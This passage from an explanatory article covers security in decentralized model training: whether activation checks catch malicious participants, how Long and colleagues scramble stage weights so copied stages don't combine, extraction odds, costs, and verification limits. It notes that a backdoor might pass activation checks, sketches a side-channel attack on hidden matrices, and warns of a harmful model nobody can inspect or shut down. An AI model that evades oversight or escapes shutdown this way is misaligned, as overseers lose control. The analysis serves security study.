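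These results depend on favourable conditions: fewer than half of the participants in each stage are malicious, the first and last stages are honest, and training begins with only honest participants. The attacks tested were meant to disrupt training. A backdoor might leave the activations looking normal on ordinary inputs, so the results don't show that the method would catch one.

### Participants who copy the model

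A participant who receives the full weights can copy the model without querying it. INTELLECT-2 sent 62 gigabytes of weights to its workers after each update, which took about 14 minutes on average. Prime Intellect published the model anyway, so copying did no harm.

Copying is a serious problem if contributors expect to earn money from the finished model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that anyone with the weights could run the model more cheaply in one data centre and undercut the network. It therefore proposes "protocol models", which nobody can extract without using more computing power than training from scratch would take.

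Splitting the model by layers doesn't by itself stop a participant from assembling the whole model, because they can leave, rejoin under another name and collect a different stage each time. Long and colleagues prevent this by repeatedly changing the weights so that stages collected at different times don't work together.

Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 2 and the second by 3, so the model multiplies by 6. The first stage multiplies its weight by a random number, 5, and the second divides its weight by 5. The weights become 10 and 0.6, and the model still multiplies by 6. At the next change, the random number is 4 and the weights become 40 and 0.15. An attacker who combines the first stage's old weight, 10, with the second's new weight, 0.15, gets a model that multiplies by 1.5.

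In a real model, a random invertible matrix takes the place of the random number. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the matrix has 2,048 rows and columns. It is the same kind of unknown matrix as the G that remains when an attacker extracts a language model's last layer.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete set of matching stages as

(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages, and T is the number of time steps. With ten stages, ten copies of each and 0.1% of the machines, the chance over a million steps is below one in a billion. With 1% of the machines, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer rules out success. A million steps take about a year if the weights change every 30 seconds, as in the researchers' cost estimates.

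### Costs and untested assumptions

When a model is in use, changing its weights every 30 seconds adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. It adds 1.6% to training time. Rounding errors build up in a model that is no longer being trained, so each participant has to keep a high-precision copy of its weights. With such copies, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the output.

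An attacker can also combine mismatched stages and retrain the result. In a test on the billion-parameter Llama model, the combined model initially performed about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. An attacker could still save up to 40% of the computation, so the design doesn't meet the stricter definition of a protocol model.

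Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest. They simulated the system on one machine and didn't test side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing. An attacker who saw a stage's activations for the same input at two different times could calculate the missing matrix. The researchers consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent.

Changing the weights also makes it harder to check participants' work. A TOPLOC validator has to run the whole model, which nobody in this design can do alone. A SENTINEL verifier would have to convert its running averages after every change, so it would need to know the random matrices. Participants would then have to trust the verifier not to use the matrices to match stages from different times.

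Nobody can inspect the complete weights for safety problems, and Long and colleagues warn that such a network could host a harmful model that nobody can shut down.

Hidden weights also don't prevent distillation, because the network earns its money by selling answers.
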